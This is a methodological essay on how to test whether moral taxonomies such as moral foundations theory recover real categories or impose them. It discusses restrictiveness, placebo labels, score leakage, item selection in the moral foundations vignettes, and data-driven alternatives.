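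Researchers can calculate the restrictiveness of simple category models without simulations. Suppose 74 acts have independent random severities, and the baseline predicts the average severity for every act. Each parameter that a linear model adds to the baseline then explains 1/73 of the variance on average.

| Model of 74 acts | Parameters beyond the average | Random variance explained | Restrictiveness |
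|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels for five categories | 4 | 5% | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum of five graded scores | 5 | 7% | 0.93 |
| The same, plus squares and products of scores | 20 | 27% | 0.73 |
| A separate score for each act | 73 | 100% | 0 |

Explaining 31 percent of the variance in real severities would be only slightly more than the model with 20 parameters achieves on random numbers, but nearly six times what plain labels achieve on them.

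Holding out whole acts removes this advantage. Predicting new acts from the averages of five random categories would give about 5 percent more squared error than predicting them from the overall average, because the category averages differ only by chance. Restrictiveness therefore matters most for variance shares and for held-out comparisons that reuse the training acts.

### Reading restrictiveness with completeness

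The restrictiveness paper's main example concerns how much money people consider equal in value to a gamble. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities, is 95 percent complete on real data and has a restrictiveness of 0.28. Disappointment aversion, in which people especially dislike outcomes worse than the gamble's value to them, is 27 percent complete and has a restrictiveness of 0.47.

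Both measures use squared error here, so subtracting restrictiveness from 1 gives a model's improvement over the baseline on made-up data. This is 72 percent for prospect theory and 53 percent for disappointment aversion. Prospect theory fits almost any data fairly well, but it fits real people's choices better than made-up data. Disappointment aversion fits real choices much worse than made-up data, so it rules out patterns that real people show.

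With squared error and the average as the baseline, completeness equals the share of variance explained. The five moral foundations are therefore 31 percent complete on American vignette severities, compared with about 5 percent on random severities. The foundations rule out many possible patterns of severity, and these restrictions are at least partly correct. Fudenberg and colleagues prefer one model to another if it is both more complete and more restrictive. If each model is ahead on one measure, they leave the choice to the researcher.

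The answer also depends on which made-up data sets are included. The gambling study excluded those in which people valued a plainly worse gamble more highly. A moral study might similarly exclude data in which doing more harm makes an act less wrong. A graded harm score would fit much of the remaining data, so it would count as less restrictive. That would be appropriate, because predicting that people find more harm worse doesn't require a moral taxonomy.

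A theory can also rule things out through the parameter values its supporters consider plausible. Einsiedler examined formulas and parameter values separately for theories of gambling. The formulas excluded little conceivable behaviour, but parameter values from earlier studies excluded most of what the formulas allowed. Moral foundations theory gives no weights, so it is compatible with any five category averages. A version that specified the order of those averages in advance would rule out 119 of the 120 possible orders.

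In psychometrics, the opposite of restrictiveness is called fitting propensity, a model's tendency to fit arbitrary data well. Bonifay and Cai found that bifactor models, where each item loads on one general factor and one narrower factor, fit even random data well. Zakharin and Bates's 13-factor model of the MFQ also has a general factor and many narrower ones, so its high CFI needs a comparison with the model's fit to meaningless data before it counts as support for the foundations among those factors.

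### Fit and simplicity in one score

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and simplicity in a single number, based on the idea that a good theory makes the data shorter to write down. The description length of the data is

$$L = -\log P_{\text{best}}(\text{data}) + \log \sum_{\text{all possible data}} P_{\text{best}}(\text{data})$$

where $P_{\text{best}}$ is the highest probability that the model can give a data set when its parameters suit that data set as well as possible. The first term is small if the model fits the real data well. The second is a penalty that grows with the model's ability to fit other data. The model with the smallest total wins.

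Suppose ten people choose whether kicking a dog or mocking a stammer is worse. Both acts have the care label, so a model that uses only that label gives each choice a probability of 50 percent. It has no scores to adjust, so its probabilities for the 1,024 possible sets of answers add up to 1, and its penalty is $\log 1 = 0$. A model with a separate score for each act can be fitted to each set of answers. If we fit it to each set in turn and add up the probabilities it gives those sets, the total is 4.66, so its penalty is $\log 4.66 \approx 1.54$.

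If people split 7 to 3, the separate scores improve the fit by only 0.82, and the comparison favors the label. If they split 8 to 2, the improvement is 1.93, and the comparison favors the separate scores.

Large samples still lead to the rejection of every taxonomy when models are compared by description length. If a label predicts an even split and 10,000 people split 52 to 48, separate scores improve the fit by 8.0 and add a penalty of only 4.8. They therefore have the shorter description length, even though the label's prediction is off by just two percentage points.

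Description length measures a model's flexibility better than counting its parameters does. Cueva compares expected utility theory with a theory in which people distort probabilities but value money linearly. Each has two parameters, but the penalty is 1.88 for expected utility theory and 5.12 for the other, because the two parameters of expected utility theory have overlapping effects. In simulations where expected utility theory was true, AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that count parameters, selected it 48 percent of the time. Cross-validation, which scores models on held-out data, selected it 68 percent of the time, and description length selected it 99 percent of the time.

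In some of the cross-validation comparisons, expected utility theory predicted less accurately than its competitors because its parameters were hard to estimate, which made its predictions unstable. In a small moral dataset, a true taxonomy with poorly estimated weights could likewise predict less accurately than a false but more flexible model.

The logarithm of Cueva's likelihood-based version of restrictiveness equals the penalty apart from a constant. Description length can therefore rank two models when one is more complete and the other more restrictive. But computing the penalty requires the model's best fit to every possible data set, or a good approximation. That is feasible for a model with five category weights, but probably not for a fine-tuned language model.

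### Shuffling the labels

In an earlier version of the restrictiveness paper, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) mention another option, ranking a model's fit to real data among its fits to random data. A placebo taxonomy applies this idea to categories. The researcher keeps the real severities and shuffles the labels, so that 26 random vignettes are labeled "care", 12 "fairness", 14 "authority", 13 "loyalty" and 9 "sanctity".

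Random groups still explain some variance, because their averages differ by chance. If the severities of all $n$ acts have variance $S^2$, the average of a random group of $n_c$ acts has variance $\frac{S^2}{n_c}\left(1 - \frac{n_c}{n}\right)$. Multiplying by $n_c$ and adding up over $k$ groups gives $(k-1)S^2$, out of a total of $(n-1)S^2$. The expected share is therefore

$$\frac{k-1}{n-1} = \frac{4}{73} \approx 5\%$$

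The group sizes cancel out of the average. If severities are normally distributed, a random grouping explains more than 13 percent about one time in 20, and at least 31 percent about three times in 100,000. The real foundations explain 31 percent in the United States and 38 percent in the United Kingdom, so their labels clearly carry information about how severe people find these vignettes.

The evidence from the MFQ is weaker, even though the foundations explain almost the same share of its variance. With only 30 items, random groups explain 4/29, or about 14 percent, on average. About one in 18 random groupings explains at least the observed 30 percent.

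These comparisons are approximate because the published shares come from a hierarchical model. Its formula counts uncertainty about the category averages as variation within categories, which lowers the share roughly as adjusted $R^2$ does. Shuffled labels would probably give a share closer to zero under that formula than the simple calculation suggests. If so, the MFQ's 30 percent is equivalent to about 40 percent on the simpler measure, and a random grouping would reach that level only about one time in 90. Refitting the published model a few hundred times with shuffled labels would settle the matter.

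The same method works for factor analysis. One could randomly assign the 30 MFQ items to five sets of six, fit the five-factor model, and repeat. Each set should contain three relevance ratings and three agreement statements, as the real foundations do, because items in the same format tend to correlate. The real model's CFI of 0.724 in the British sample would compare well with a random average of 0.60, but not with one of 0.71.

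Sorting the vignettes into five groups by severity gives an upper limit to set against random labels. If severities are normally distributed, the best such grouping explains about 92 percent of the variance, or 91 percent with the real group sizes. The foundations are between 29 and 38 percent of the way from random labels to this maximum. Researchers should not want a taxonomy to reach this maximum. Categories called "appalling", "bad", "middling", "minor" and "trivial" would explain nearly all the variance, but they would be useless because one has to know how severe an act is before sorting it.

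### How category scores leak the verdict

Graded category scores can have the same defect in a less obvious form. A care score, for example, may partly reflect how wrong the act seems overall, which psychologists call a halo effect. Debot and Marra note that even a model restricted to named concepts is fully interpretable only if its designers prevent this kind of leakage.

A little leakage of the overall verdict into each score can make a taxonomy seem to fit very well. Suppose a rater's scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity are each just the public's overall verdict plus independent noise with the same variance as the verdict. None of the scores then contains anything specific to its category. Each score alone explains 50 percent of the variance in the verdict, but their average explains 83 percent because most of the noise cancels out. The scores would correlate with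 one another at only 0.5, which a researcher might easily accept as normal.

Much higher correlations occur in practice. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four language models compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93, even though the models had instructions not to mix criteria. If all ten correlations among five scores were 0.93, a single dimension would account for 94 percent of the scores' variance.

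A halo effect may not explain all of this. The answers in that comparison came from models ranging from GPT-4 to one with 125 million parameters, and a very weak model is likely to be worse at almost everything. The instructions also said that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which gave two supposedly separate criteria a common cue.

The five criterion scores explained 74 percent of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, but only about 10 percent in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B when it judged without writing out its reasoning, so the overall verdict was not simply a summary of the scores. High correlations between categories are therefore a reason to check for leakage, but they can't measure how much of the verdict has leaked. These judgments were about answer quality, so the figures may be different for moral categories.

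### Checking for leakage

The simplest check for leakage is to replace graded scores with hard labels, one category per act. A single label out of five can carry much less information about the verdict than five scores can. If prediction gets worse, the scores may have leaked the verdict, but hard labels also discard real differences in how much harm acts do.

Hard labels also cause problems when an act fits several categories. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a system that sorted language models' reasoning errors by applying a series of tests in order. About half of the errors fit more than one category. Swapping two of the tests changed the most common label for 11 of 12 models, and one category's share varied by 50 percentage points across all effective orders. Researchers who use hard labels should therefore let raters mark several categories, or at least test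 whether the order of the questions changes the results.

Another check is to get the scores from raters who haven't seen anyone's choices or given an overall verdict. Ideally, each rater or each run of the language model would score only one category. When Feuer and colleagues separated the criteria this way, the scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed much the same. Raters can still form an overall opinion privately, so it helps to ask more factual questions, such as whether anyone was physically hurt or whether the person broke a promise.

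A more direct test for leakage uses placebo categories. The same rater scores every act on five invented categories, whose definitions are about as long as the real ones but have nothing to do with morality. These scores shouldn't predict which act people find worse. In the earlier worked example, the real category scores improved log loss by 0.083. If placebo scores improved it by 0.053, that would be 64 percent of the gain without measuring any moral category. The researcher would then give a model both sets of scores to see how much the real ones add.

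If the five scores correlate strongly, one can compare a model that uses all of them with a model that uses only their average. If the average predicts held-out choices just as well, the distinctions between the categories add nothing to prediction. This is true whether the scores correlate because of a halo effect or because the acts really violate several foundations at once.

Agreement with existing labels is a poor substitute for these checks. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that, in five public datasets for testing language-model judges, rules that ignored the quality being judged reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels. A category scorer that agrees with human labels 65 percent of the time may likewise be using length or tone.

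### Matched control concepts

Shuffled labels are a weak control because almost any sensible way of sorting acts will explain more than chance. A harder test compares the moral categories with other meaningful categories constructed in the same way. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) makes this comparison inside a small language model, OLMo-2 1B.

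Reblitz-Richardson used 40 pairs of sentences for each of six moral foundations, the five original ones plus liberty. One sentence in each pair was about the foundation, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. For each foundation, a simple classifier, called a probe, learned to distinguish the two kinds of sentence using the model's internal activity. Each probe defines a direction in that activity, and the cosine between two directions measures their similarity, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones.

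| Six concepts | Neutral sentences | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | A matched one for each sentence | 0.26 |
| Non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment | A matched one for each sentence | 0.013 |
| Non-moral concepts | One shared set for all six | 0.53 |

The foundations' average of 0.26 is hard to interpret without the other two rows. The moral directions have a lot in common compared with the matched non-moral concepts, but they seem to have less in common than the non-moral concepts that share neutral sentences. The matched comparison is the fair one, because using the same neutral sentences for every concept makes the directions similar for reasons unrelated to the concepts.

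Controls also show that two results are weak evidence for the taxonomy. The probes detected every foundation with perfect or near-perfect accuracy, but they detected the non-moral concepts just as well. The six moral directions spanned five dimensions, but that is the maximum for six directions under this method, and six random directions reach it too.

Reblitz-Richardson didn't control for emotion. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and only one of the six non-moral concepts, sentiment, was about feeling. Six emotional but non-moral concepts might have as much in common with one another as the moral foundations do.

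The study also tested whether care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another, as the theory predicts. This placebo test compared the predicted grouping with every other way to split six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such splits in total, so the lowest possible $p$-value was 0.10, and the test couldn't have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. The $p$-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, which doesn't support the predicted grouping but is only weak evidence against it.

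None of these results measures human moral judgment. No people made any choices, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the sentences from human-written examples for each foundation, so the categories were already in the material. The results are more relevant to the use of language models as raters. If a model represents care and sanctity in partly the same way, the overlap could affect its scores for both. This is a guess, since no model scored anything in the study and similar directions don't guarantee correlated scores.

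The method would transfer well to human data. For the vignettes, a matched control could use five categories based on where an act takes place: home, school, work, the street and online. The researcher would write as many vignettes for each setting as for each foundation and try to match them for emotional intensity. The researcher would then keep only those that at least 60 percent of raters put in the intended category, as with the original vignettes. If setting explained 25 percent of the variance in severity, the foundations' 31 percent would look much less impressive than it does next to the 5 percent from shuffled labels.

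## When categories were imposed and when they were recovered

If researchers write the items to fit a moral taxonomy, it can easily beat a placebo taxonomy with shuffled labels. The comparison can show that the real labels carry information, but not whether that information comes from people's morals or from how researchers wrote and chose the items.

A procedure recovers categories if different judgments from people could have led it to return different categories, and imposes them if it would have returned the same ones regardless. In practice this is a matter of degree. Suppose a study would find the five foundations 95 percent of the time if moral judgment were organised that way, and 90 percent of the time if it weren't. Finding them then multiplies the odds in favour of the taxonomy by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. If the second figure were 5 percent, the same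 finding would multiply the odds by 19.

A study can impose categories in one step and test them in another. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) averaged a language model's internal activity over vignettes labelled with one foundation and subtracted the average over other vignettes. This gives one direction per foundation, so five labels always produce five directions, whatever the model has learned. They then tested whether the directions could separate Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, without giving the model those labels. This test could have failed, but they report that it succeeded. Because the posts were also labelled with the theory's categories, the result shows that the models can distinguish those categories, but not that they would have arrived at them unprompted, so the claim that the structure "naturally emerges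 from pretraining" goes further than the evidence.

### The argument that researchers imposed the foundations

Critics of MFT can argue as follows.

1. Researchers wrote the items to fit the categories.
2. They dropped the items that fitted badly.
3. They fixed the number of categories before the analysis.
4. So a good fit reflects how they built the test and says little about morality.

Selection alone really can produce clean categories. Suppose acts blend harm and disloyalty in every proportion, with no gap anywhere. Spread them evenly along a quarter circle, with pure harm at 0 degrees and pure disloyalty at 90, and let the correlation between people's judgments of two acts be the cosine of the angle between them. A researcher who keeps only the acts within 15 degrees of either end keeps a third of them. Any two acts at the same end now correlate at 0.97 or more, and any two at opposite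 ends correlate at 0.5 or less. They look like two natural kinds, but the researcher made the gap between them. (The two dimensions are real in this example. Only the boundary is invented.)

### How Clifford and colleagues built the vignettes

The MFV are a good place to test the argument, because Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues (2015), in *Moral foundations vignettes*, documented each step.

They wrote each item to fit one foundation and tried to remove any reference to the others, so the care vignettes focus on strangers (to keep out loyalty) and avoid differences in rank (to keep out authority and liberty). After some testing, they settled on three guidelines for loyalty violations: the act happens in public, a rival group is involved, and the person is an identifiable member or spokesperson of the group. They also avoided betrayals with overt harm. They acknowledge that this makes loyalty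 narrower than usual. Many real betrayals hurt somebody, and those cases would show whether care and loyalty are distinct.

The screening also used the theory's own terms. About 30 people rated each vignette and picked the main reason it was wrong. The options were the five foundations, liberty, and a statement that the act wasn't wrong and none of the reasons applied. Someone who thought an act was wrong because it was dishonest, or just very odd, had no way to say so. A vignette passed if at least 60 percent chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20 percent chose any other. With 30 raters, a vignette that only half the population would classify as intended has an 18 percent chance of reaching 60 percent by luck. Clifford and colleagues also reworded some of the vignettes that failed and tested them again.

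Passing this screen doesn't guarantee that a factor analysis will find the foundations, because the screen was about people's reasons, while the factor analysis was about how severity ratings vary from person to person. Everyone could agree that booing your own team is wrong because it is disloyal, yet the people who condemn it most strongly could be no harsher than average on other betrayals.

Clifford and colleagues also did not fix the number of factors. In their second study, 416 attentive respondents rated all the vignettes, and a parallel analysis of the 116 moral ones suggested nine factors. They dismissed two as not meaningful, leaving emotional harm, physical harm (mostly to animals), fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. All 16 loyalty vignettes loaded on one factor and all 17 authority vignettes on another, although these two foundations tend to merge in the MFQ.

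Some results went against expectations, which is the best sign that the procedure could have contradicted the predefined taxonomy. The liberty factor was mainly about coercion within families, and vignettes about bosses and teachers hardly loaded on it. Four fairness vignettes loaded on authority. The most interesting failures were two vignettes in which a teenager urinates in a crowded pool and another secretly uses a stranger's toothbrush. The sanctity foundation supposedly began as a defence against disease, and these are very clear examples of contamination, yet they loaded at only 0.13 and 0.11 on the sanctity factor.

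The correlations between the factors also fit the theory poorly. MFT groups authority with loyalty and sanctity, and care with fairness. This grouping was clear on the MFQ but mostly disappeared when people judged the acts in the vignettes. The same people's authority scores correlated at 0.70 with loyalty and 0.39 with care on the MFQ, but at 0.61 with loyalty and 0.63 with emotional harm on the vignettes.

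Clifford and colleagues then made a second selection, recommending 90 vignettes that loaded above 0.3 on the intended factor and on no other. They dropped the pool and toothbrush vignettes, and eight of the ten remaining sanctity vignettes concern sexual behaviour or a marriage between cousins. They also dropped four of the seven vignettes about physical harm to a human, including a slap in a parking lot and a cup of hot coffee thrown at a rival. In the recommended set, no adult physically hurts another adult. A factor analysis of this set therefore uses items that have already passed much the same test, and excludes the items that provided evidence against the taxonomy.

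Even a selected set of items doesn't always fit the predefined taxonomy. *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior* used 74 of the vignettes in Italy and found a CFI of 0.730 for five factors and 0.695 for two, with an RMSEA of 0.096 for both. None of these values is acceptable by the usual standards.

The first two premises are true of the vignettes. The third is false of the exploratory analysis but true of the confirmatory analysis that followed, in which Clifford and colleagues compared models with two to eight factors. Going from two broad factors to the five foundations plus liberty cut the excess misfit by 26 percent, and splitting care into three kinds of harm cut what remained by another 14 percent. In the British MFQ data, going from two factors to five foundations cut it by only 8 percent. The vignettes therefore support the foundations better than the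 questionnaire does. But every model grouped the acts by foundation or by kind of harm, and none by anything else, such as whether they happen at school, at work or at home.

Researchers still build items this way. *'It's not just immoral!'*, a 2025 study of how people dehumanise wrongdoers, used 61 behaviours and took many of the moral ones from the MFV. The study is based on the view that one act can violate several foundations, but most of its items are meant as textbook examples of violating just one.

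### Strange and severe scenarios

Items can also differ in ways their authors didn't intend. Gray and Keeney (2015), in *Impure or Just Weird?*, argue that the sanctity scenarios in this literature differ from the harm scenarios in strangeness and severity as well as in content. People may judge sex with a frozen chicken differently from a slap because it is impure or because it is strange. Researchers who used only the standard scenarios couldn't tell whether a sanctity factor reflected impurity or strangeness.

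The vignettes differ in severity between categories, with average wrongness on a scale from 0 to 4 ranging from 2.0 for loyalty to 2.8 for sanctity. Researchers can fix this by choosing acts of similar severity, but strangeness is harder to match because it is difficult to think of an ordinary sanctity violation that isn't also rude or harmful.

Some evidence for a separate purity category doesn't depend on comparing averages. Rottman and Young (2019) varied how often people committed a transgression and how large it was. Judgments of harm depended heavily on both, while judgments of purity violations changed relatively little. Designing an act to be impure doesn't by itself determine how much its frequency or size will affect judgments, so the result could easily have been different.

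Purity judgments might depend less on magnitude because people faced with something bizarre don't consider how much of it there was. But when researchers tested acts that were both strange and harmful, judgments depended on magnitude, as they do for ordinary harms. This is fairly good evidence that purity differs from harm in more than strangeness, but it doesn't show whether loyalty differs from authority.

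### Predicting the factors from the wording alone

Wormley and colleagues found that part of the MFQ's structure comes from its two answer formats, and more of it may come from how the items are worded. If an author writes six items about national pride, people will probably answer them alike, partly because the items mean nearly the same thing.

Researchers can measure this effect without surveying anyone, using a procedure that Yanitski and Westbury (2026) describe in *semanticfa*. They measure how similar two items are in meaning by taking the cosine between the items' embeddings. They then run an ordinary factor analysis on the table of cosines instead of the usual table of correlations between answers.

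In a test on 50 personality items that 874,434 people had answered, the similarity of two items' embeddings correlated at 0.46 with how alike people answered them. The analysis kept five factors, the expected number, but only three corresponded mainly to single traits, while the other two mixed extraversion with agreeableness. Embeddings also capture opposites poorly, so "I talk a lot" and "I don't talk a lot" come out as similar although people answer them in opposite ways.

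Other results that Yanitski and Westbury review vary a lot. In some workplace surveys, similarity of meaning explained 47 to 79 percent of the variance in the correlations between answers. Hommel and Arslan trained a model to predict such correlations, and its predictions for new items correlated at 0.59 with the true correlations between items and at 0.84 with those between whole scales. An early method predicted almost nothing about a personality inventory.

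The closest case to a moral questionnaire is a survey of human values. Pellert and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, subtracted the items' average embedding from each item's embedding, which removes what the items have in common. The remaining differences reproduced the structure that researchers had found in people's answers. For the MFQ, *MoVa* (2025) used a language model to score each item's relevance to every foundation from the text alone, and several items turned out to involve more than one. The team then added another round of selection by using language models to reword some of the mixed items until only the intended foundation was left.

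A factor that can be predicted from wording is not necessarily an artefact, since items about loyalty should resemble each other in meaning if loyalty is a real concern. Yanitski and Westbury call a scale's items a "semantic proposal" about what a construct contains, and people's answers can contradict that proposal. Among 145 psychiatric symptoms, insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording, presumably because they occur together but differ in meaning. In a study of 31,697 people's answers about their character strengths, about half the models rejected on the basis of wording still fitted the answers.

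A category should still predict which answers go together after one allows for similar wording and subject matter. The sports vignettes in the MFV offer a rough check. A runner takes a shortcut in a marathon (fairness), a cheerleader boos her own team (loyalty), and a star player ignores her coach's order to come off (authority). If people's ratings mainly followed the topic, these vignettes should share a sports factor. In Clifford and colleagues' analysis, they load on their foundations instead: the runner at 0.54 on fairness, the cheerleader at 0.54 on loyalty and the star player at 0.60 on authority, each well above its loadings on the other two. For sanctity, ratings may well follow the topic, since sex loads strongly and contamination doesn't. A full test would use all 6,670 pairs of moral vignettes and predict each correlation from both the similarity of the wording and whether the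 two acts share a foundation.

### Letting the data choose the categories

One remedy is to derive the categories from the data. In *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, Landy and Bartels (2017) did this using people's expectations about character. They asked 372 people how likely a person who had done one thing would be to do another, such as whether somebody who edges past another person in a long line would also drive past an injured man on an empty road. Two kinds of act count as related if doing one makes the other seem likely.

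A cluster analysis put care, fairness, loyalty and authority violations in one group, together with plain rudeness. Purity violations, liberty violations and harmless acts such as parasailing each formed their own group. The first group therefore includes violations from both sides of MFT's broad division, which separates care and fairness from loyalty and authority.

Landy and Bartels then tested the new grouping on 100 new people, who were given one act and asked which of two others was more likely. They picked the act the grouping predicted 73.6 percent of the time, partly because purity violations are rare. After learning that someone had committed an authority violation, such as insulting the boss by email, people thought a care violation was more likely than a purity violation in 86 percent of cases, but they would probably have thought so without that information. Another 367 people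 judged acts both with and without background information. When Landy and Bartels subtracted the baseline judgments, the difference between care and purity was no longer significant ($p = 0.09$).

The new grouping still did better overall. Learning about one act raised the expected likelihood of another by 9.7 percentage points more when both acts were in the same group than when they were in different groups. The difference was 6.3 points for the MFT-style grouping. Both groupings therefore capture something about how people think of wrongdoers, and the new one has a modest advantage.

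Shirai and Watanabe (2024), in *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, clustered individual acts, both good and bad. In their study, 1,555 Japanese participants rated how relevant each of the five foundations was to short episodes. The violations fell into two clusters, one rated low on all five foundations and one rated high on all of them. Shirai and Watanabe take this to mean that people sort bad acts by how immoral they are. The good acts fell into three clusters that differed in kind: care, loyalty with authority, and loyalty with fairness.

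A repeat of the study with 1,265 people gave three clusters of violations and four of good acts. The extra clusters were for harm and purity. The number of clusters also varied with age, from two to six for the good acts. These differences mean that the method doesn't establish the right number of clusters.

The organisation Clearer Thinking analysed each person separately. It described moral scenarios on 15 dimensions and found that about eight were enough to predict most people's judgments of scenarios left out of the fitting, but the eight differed from person to person. If these differences are real, no single short list will fit everyone. They may be partly noise, though. There are 6,435 ways to choose eight dimensions from 15, and if the dimensions overlap, two people with the same morals could easily end up with different sets.

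### Bottom-up methods impose categories too

None of these studies started from a neutral sample of acts. Landy and Bartels screened 244 descriptions in five preliminary studies and kept seven violations for each of six foundations, choosing ones that clearly represented a single foundation. They also clustered the foundations rather than the acts, so their analysis could merge two foundations but could not split one or group some care violations with some fairness violations. One of the two researchers wrote all of Shirai and Watanabe's violations and good acts, in batches of about 30 per foundation.

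Landy and Bartels matched their six kinds of violation closely on severity. Average wrongness ranged only from 5.20 to 5.26 on a nine-point scale, so severity can't explain why purity stood apart. Strangeness can still explain the difference, since they describe purity violations as often highly unusual, such as writing erotic poetry about one's cat. Their study therefore leaves Gray and Keeney's objection open.

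Items written without MFT aren't necessarily neutral either. *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* factor-analysed everyday vignettes from another research tradition, after four psychiatrists removed four of the 150 as unsuitable for Iran. These vignettes were already sorted into categories such as "compassionate", "sneaky" and "unfaithful".

Researchers often average over the acts in a study and test whether a result holds across people. Theriault and Young (2018) explain that such a test only supports conclusions about those particular acts, and that generalizing to a moral domain requires treating the acts as a random sample from it. In the MFV, sanctity violations were rated 0.8 points worse than loyalty violations on average. If the 17 sanctity and 16 loyalty vignettes were random draws, the ratings that Clifford and colleagues published would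 give this gap a standard error of about 0.16, and it would look reliable. But the vignettes were not drawn at random, and no statistical formula can correct for guidelines that excluded harmful betrayals.

The choice of similarity measure also affects the result. In these made-up ratings, the last two columns show each act's two scores minus that act's average.

| Act | Harm | Disloyalty | Harm, centred | Disloyalty, centred |
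|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats up a stranger | 80 | 60 | 10 | −10 |
| Sells the team's secrets | 60 | 80 | −10 | 10 |
| Mocks a stranger's shoes | 50 | 30 | 10 | −10 |
| Cheers for a rival team | 30 | 50 | −10 | 10 |

The beating is 28 points from selling secrets with either set of scores. Its distance from mocking the shoes is 42 points with the original scores and zero with the centred ones, so the original scores group the acts by gravity and the centred scores group them by kind. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the question is about gravity or kind.

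This may explain much of what Shirai and Watanabe found about violations. They clustered the original scores, which were generally high for bad acts, so that even harm episodes averaged 51 percent relevance to betrayal. Yet the episodes for each foundation got their highest average rating on that foundation, for both violations and good acts. Participants recognised the categories, but the clustering method gave more weight to the overall level of the ratings. And because participants rated only the five foundations, a concern such as dishonesty had little chance of forming its own cluster.

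Researchers also have to name the clusters they find. Landy and Bartels call their large cluster "Propriety" and suggest that its members break explicit rules that people learn early in life. They say the name is tentative, and the likelihood ratings didn't measure anything about rules or childhood. Shirai and Watanabe's "degree of immorality" is also an interpretation, because they clustered ratings of relevance, not wrongness. Some episodes might get high ratings on everything because they are vivid, or because participants didn't distinguish much between the five questions.

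### What defenders of the theory can say

Haidt and Joseph based their list on anthropology and evolutionary theory, not on a factor analysis. Landy and Bartels test an "MFT-like" taxonomy instead of MFT itself because, they note, MFT is usually presented as a theory of evolutionary and cultural psychology, not one about concepts and categories. In *Representations of moral violations*, Landy (2016) argues that MFT is best read as a theory of how people differ in which acts they count as moral violations at all. On that reading, it doesn't much matter whether people think of disloyalty and rudeness as similar.

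Defenders also complain that critics attack a version of the theory that nobody holds. An essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology argues that several papers by Kurt Gray and colleagues, including the one with Keeney, compare a weak claim, that harm is central to morality in some very broad sense, with a caricature of MFT in which the foundations are five sealed-off modules in the brain. That may be a fair complaint about Gray's conclusions, but it doesn't answer the point about scenarios, because strange items would distort a comparison between harm and purity whether or not the mind has modules.

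Defenders who dismiss a poor fit because the foundations don't rest on factor analysis can't also count a good fit as evidence, yet researchers often cite factor analyses in support of the foundations. Defenders can consistently call both results weak evidence, but then they have to rely on the anthropology and the evolutionary arguments, which preference data hardly test.

A taxonomy can also be useful without marking a natural division. Gardeners sort places into hardiness zones by how cold the winters get. Winter temperatures vary smoothly, and the lines could be elsewhere, but gardeners can still use the zones to choose plants that will survive. Five foundations are worth having if they help a researcher cover a wide range of moral concerns or predict choices about new acts, even if another list would do as well.

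A different list of categories often fits the data about as well. In the confirmatory analysis of the MFV, splitting off physical harm gave an RMSEA of 0.049, splitting off harm to animals gave 0.048, and making both splits gave 0.047, so the three models fit almost equally well. Dungan and Young, in a chapter on moral domains, point out that researchers could keep adding domains for industriousness, modesty or wastefulness, and that the possible number "seems limitless". They want a taxonomy to explain moral judgment, though they don't object to a long list as such. Someone who proposes a new category should therefore be able to say what it predicts that the old categories didn't.

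### Evidence from weak to strong

The following list runs from the weakest evidence that categories were recovered to the strongest.

1. **The intended model fits items that its authors wrote and selected.** This is what most confirmatory analyses of moral questionnaires offer, and item selection can produce much of it.
2. **The model beats placebo taxonomies and matched rivals on those items.** The labels then carry information about people's answers, but the authors may have put it there when they wrote the items.
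3. **An exploratory analysis returns the categories without being told how many to find.** It should include every item, before anyone drops the ones that load badly. The MFV come close, although Clifford and colleagues had already screened the vignettes by the reasons people gave.
4. **The categories still predict which answers go together after allowing for wording, topic, strangeness and severity.** The sports vignettes are a small example, and they favour the foundations.
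5. **The categories differ in some way that played no part in choosing the items.** The finding that amount matters more for harm than for purity is of this kind, but it covers only two categories.
6. **Analysts who don't know the theory find the categories among independently sampled acts.** A researcher could ask a random sample of people to describe the wrongs they saw or heard about that week, have other people judge pairs of these acts, and give the results to analysts with no training in moral psychology. Separate raters would label the acts by foundation, to see whether the two groupings match. The sample would need enough acts of each kind, since choices can't reveal a concern on which the options never differ.
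7. **Several such teams reach the same categories with different methods and in different cultures.** They should use different measures of similarity as well, such as choices, expectations about character and free sorting. If teams in Iran, Japan and the United States all ended up with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, it would be very hard to argue that the researchers had put them there.
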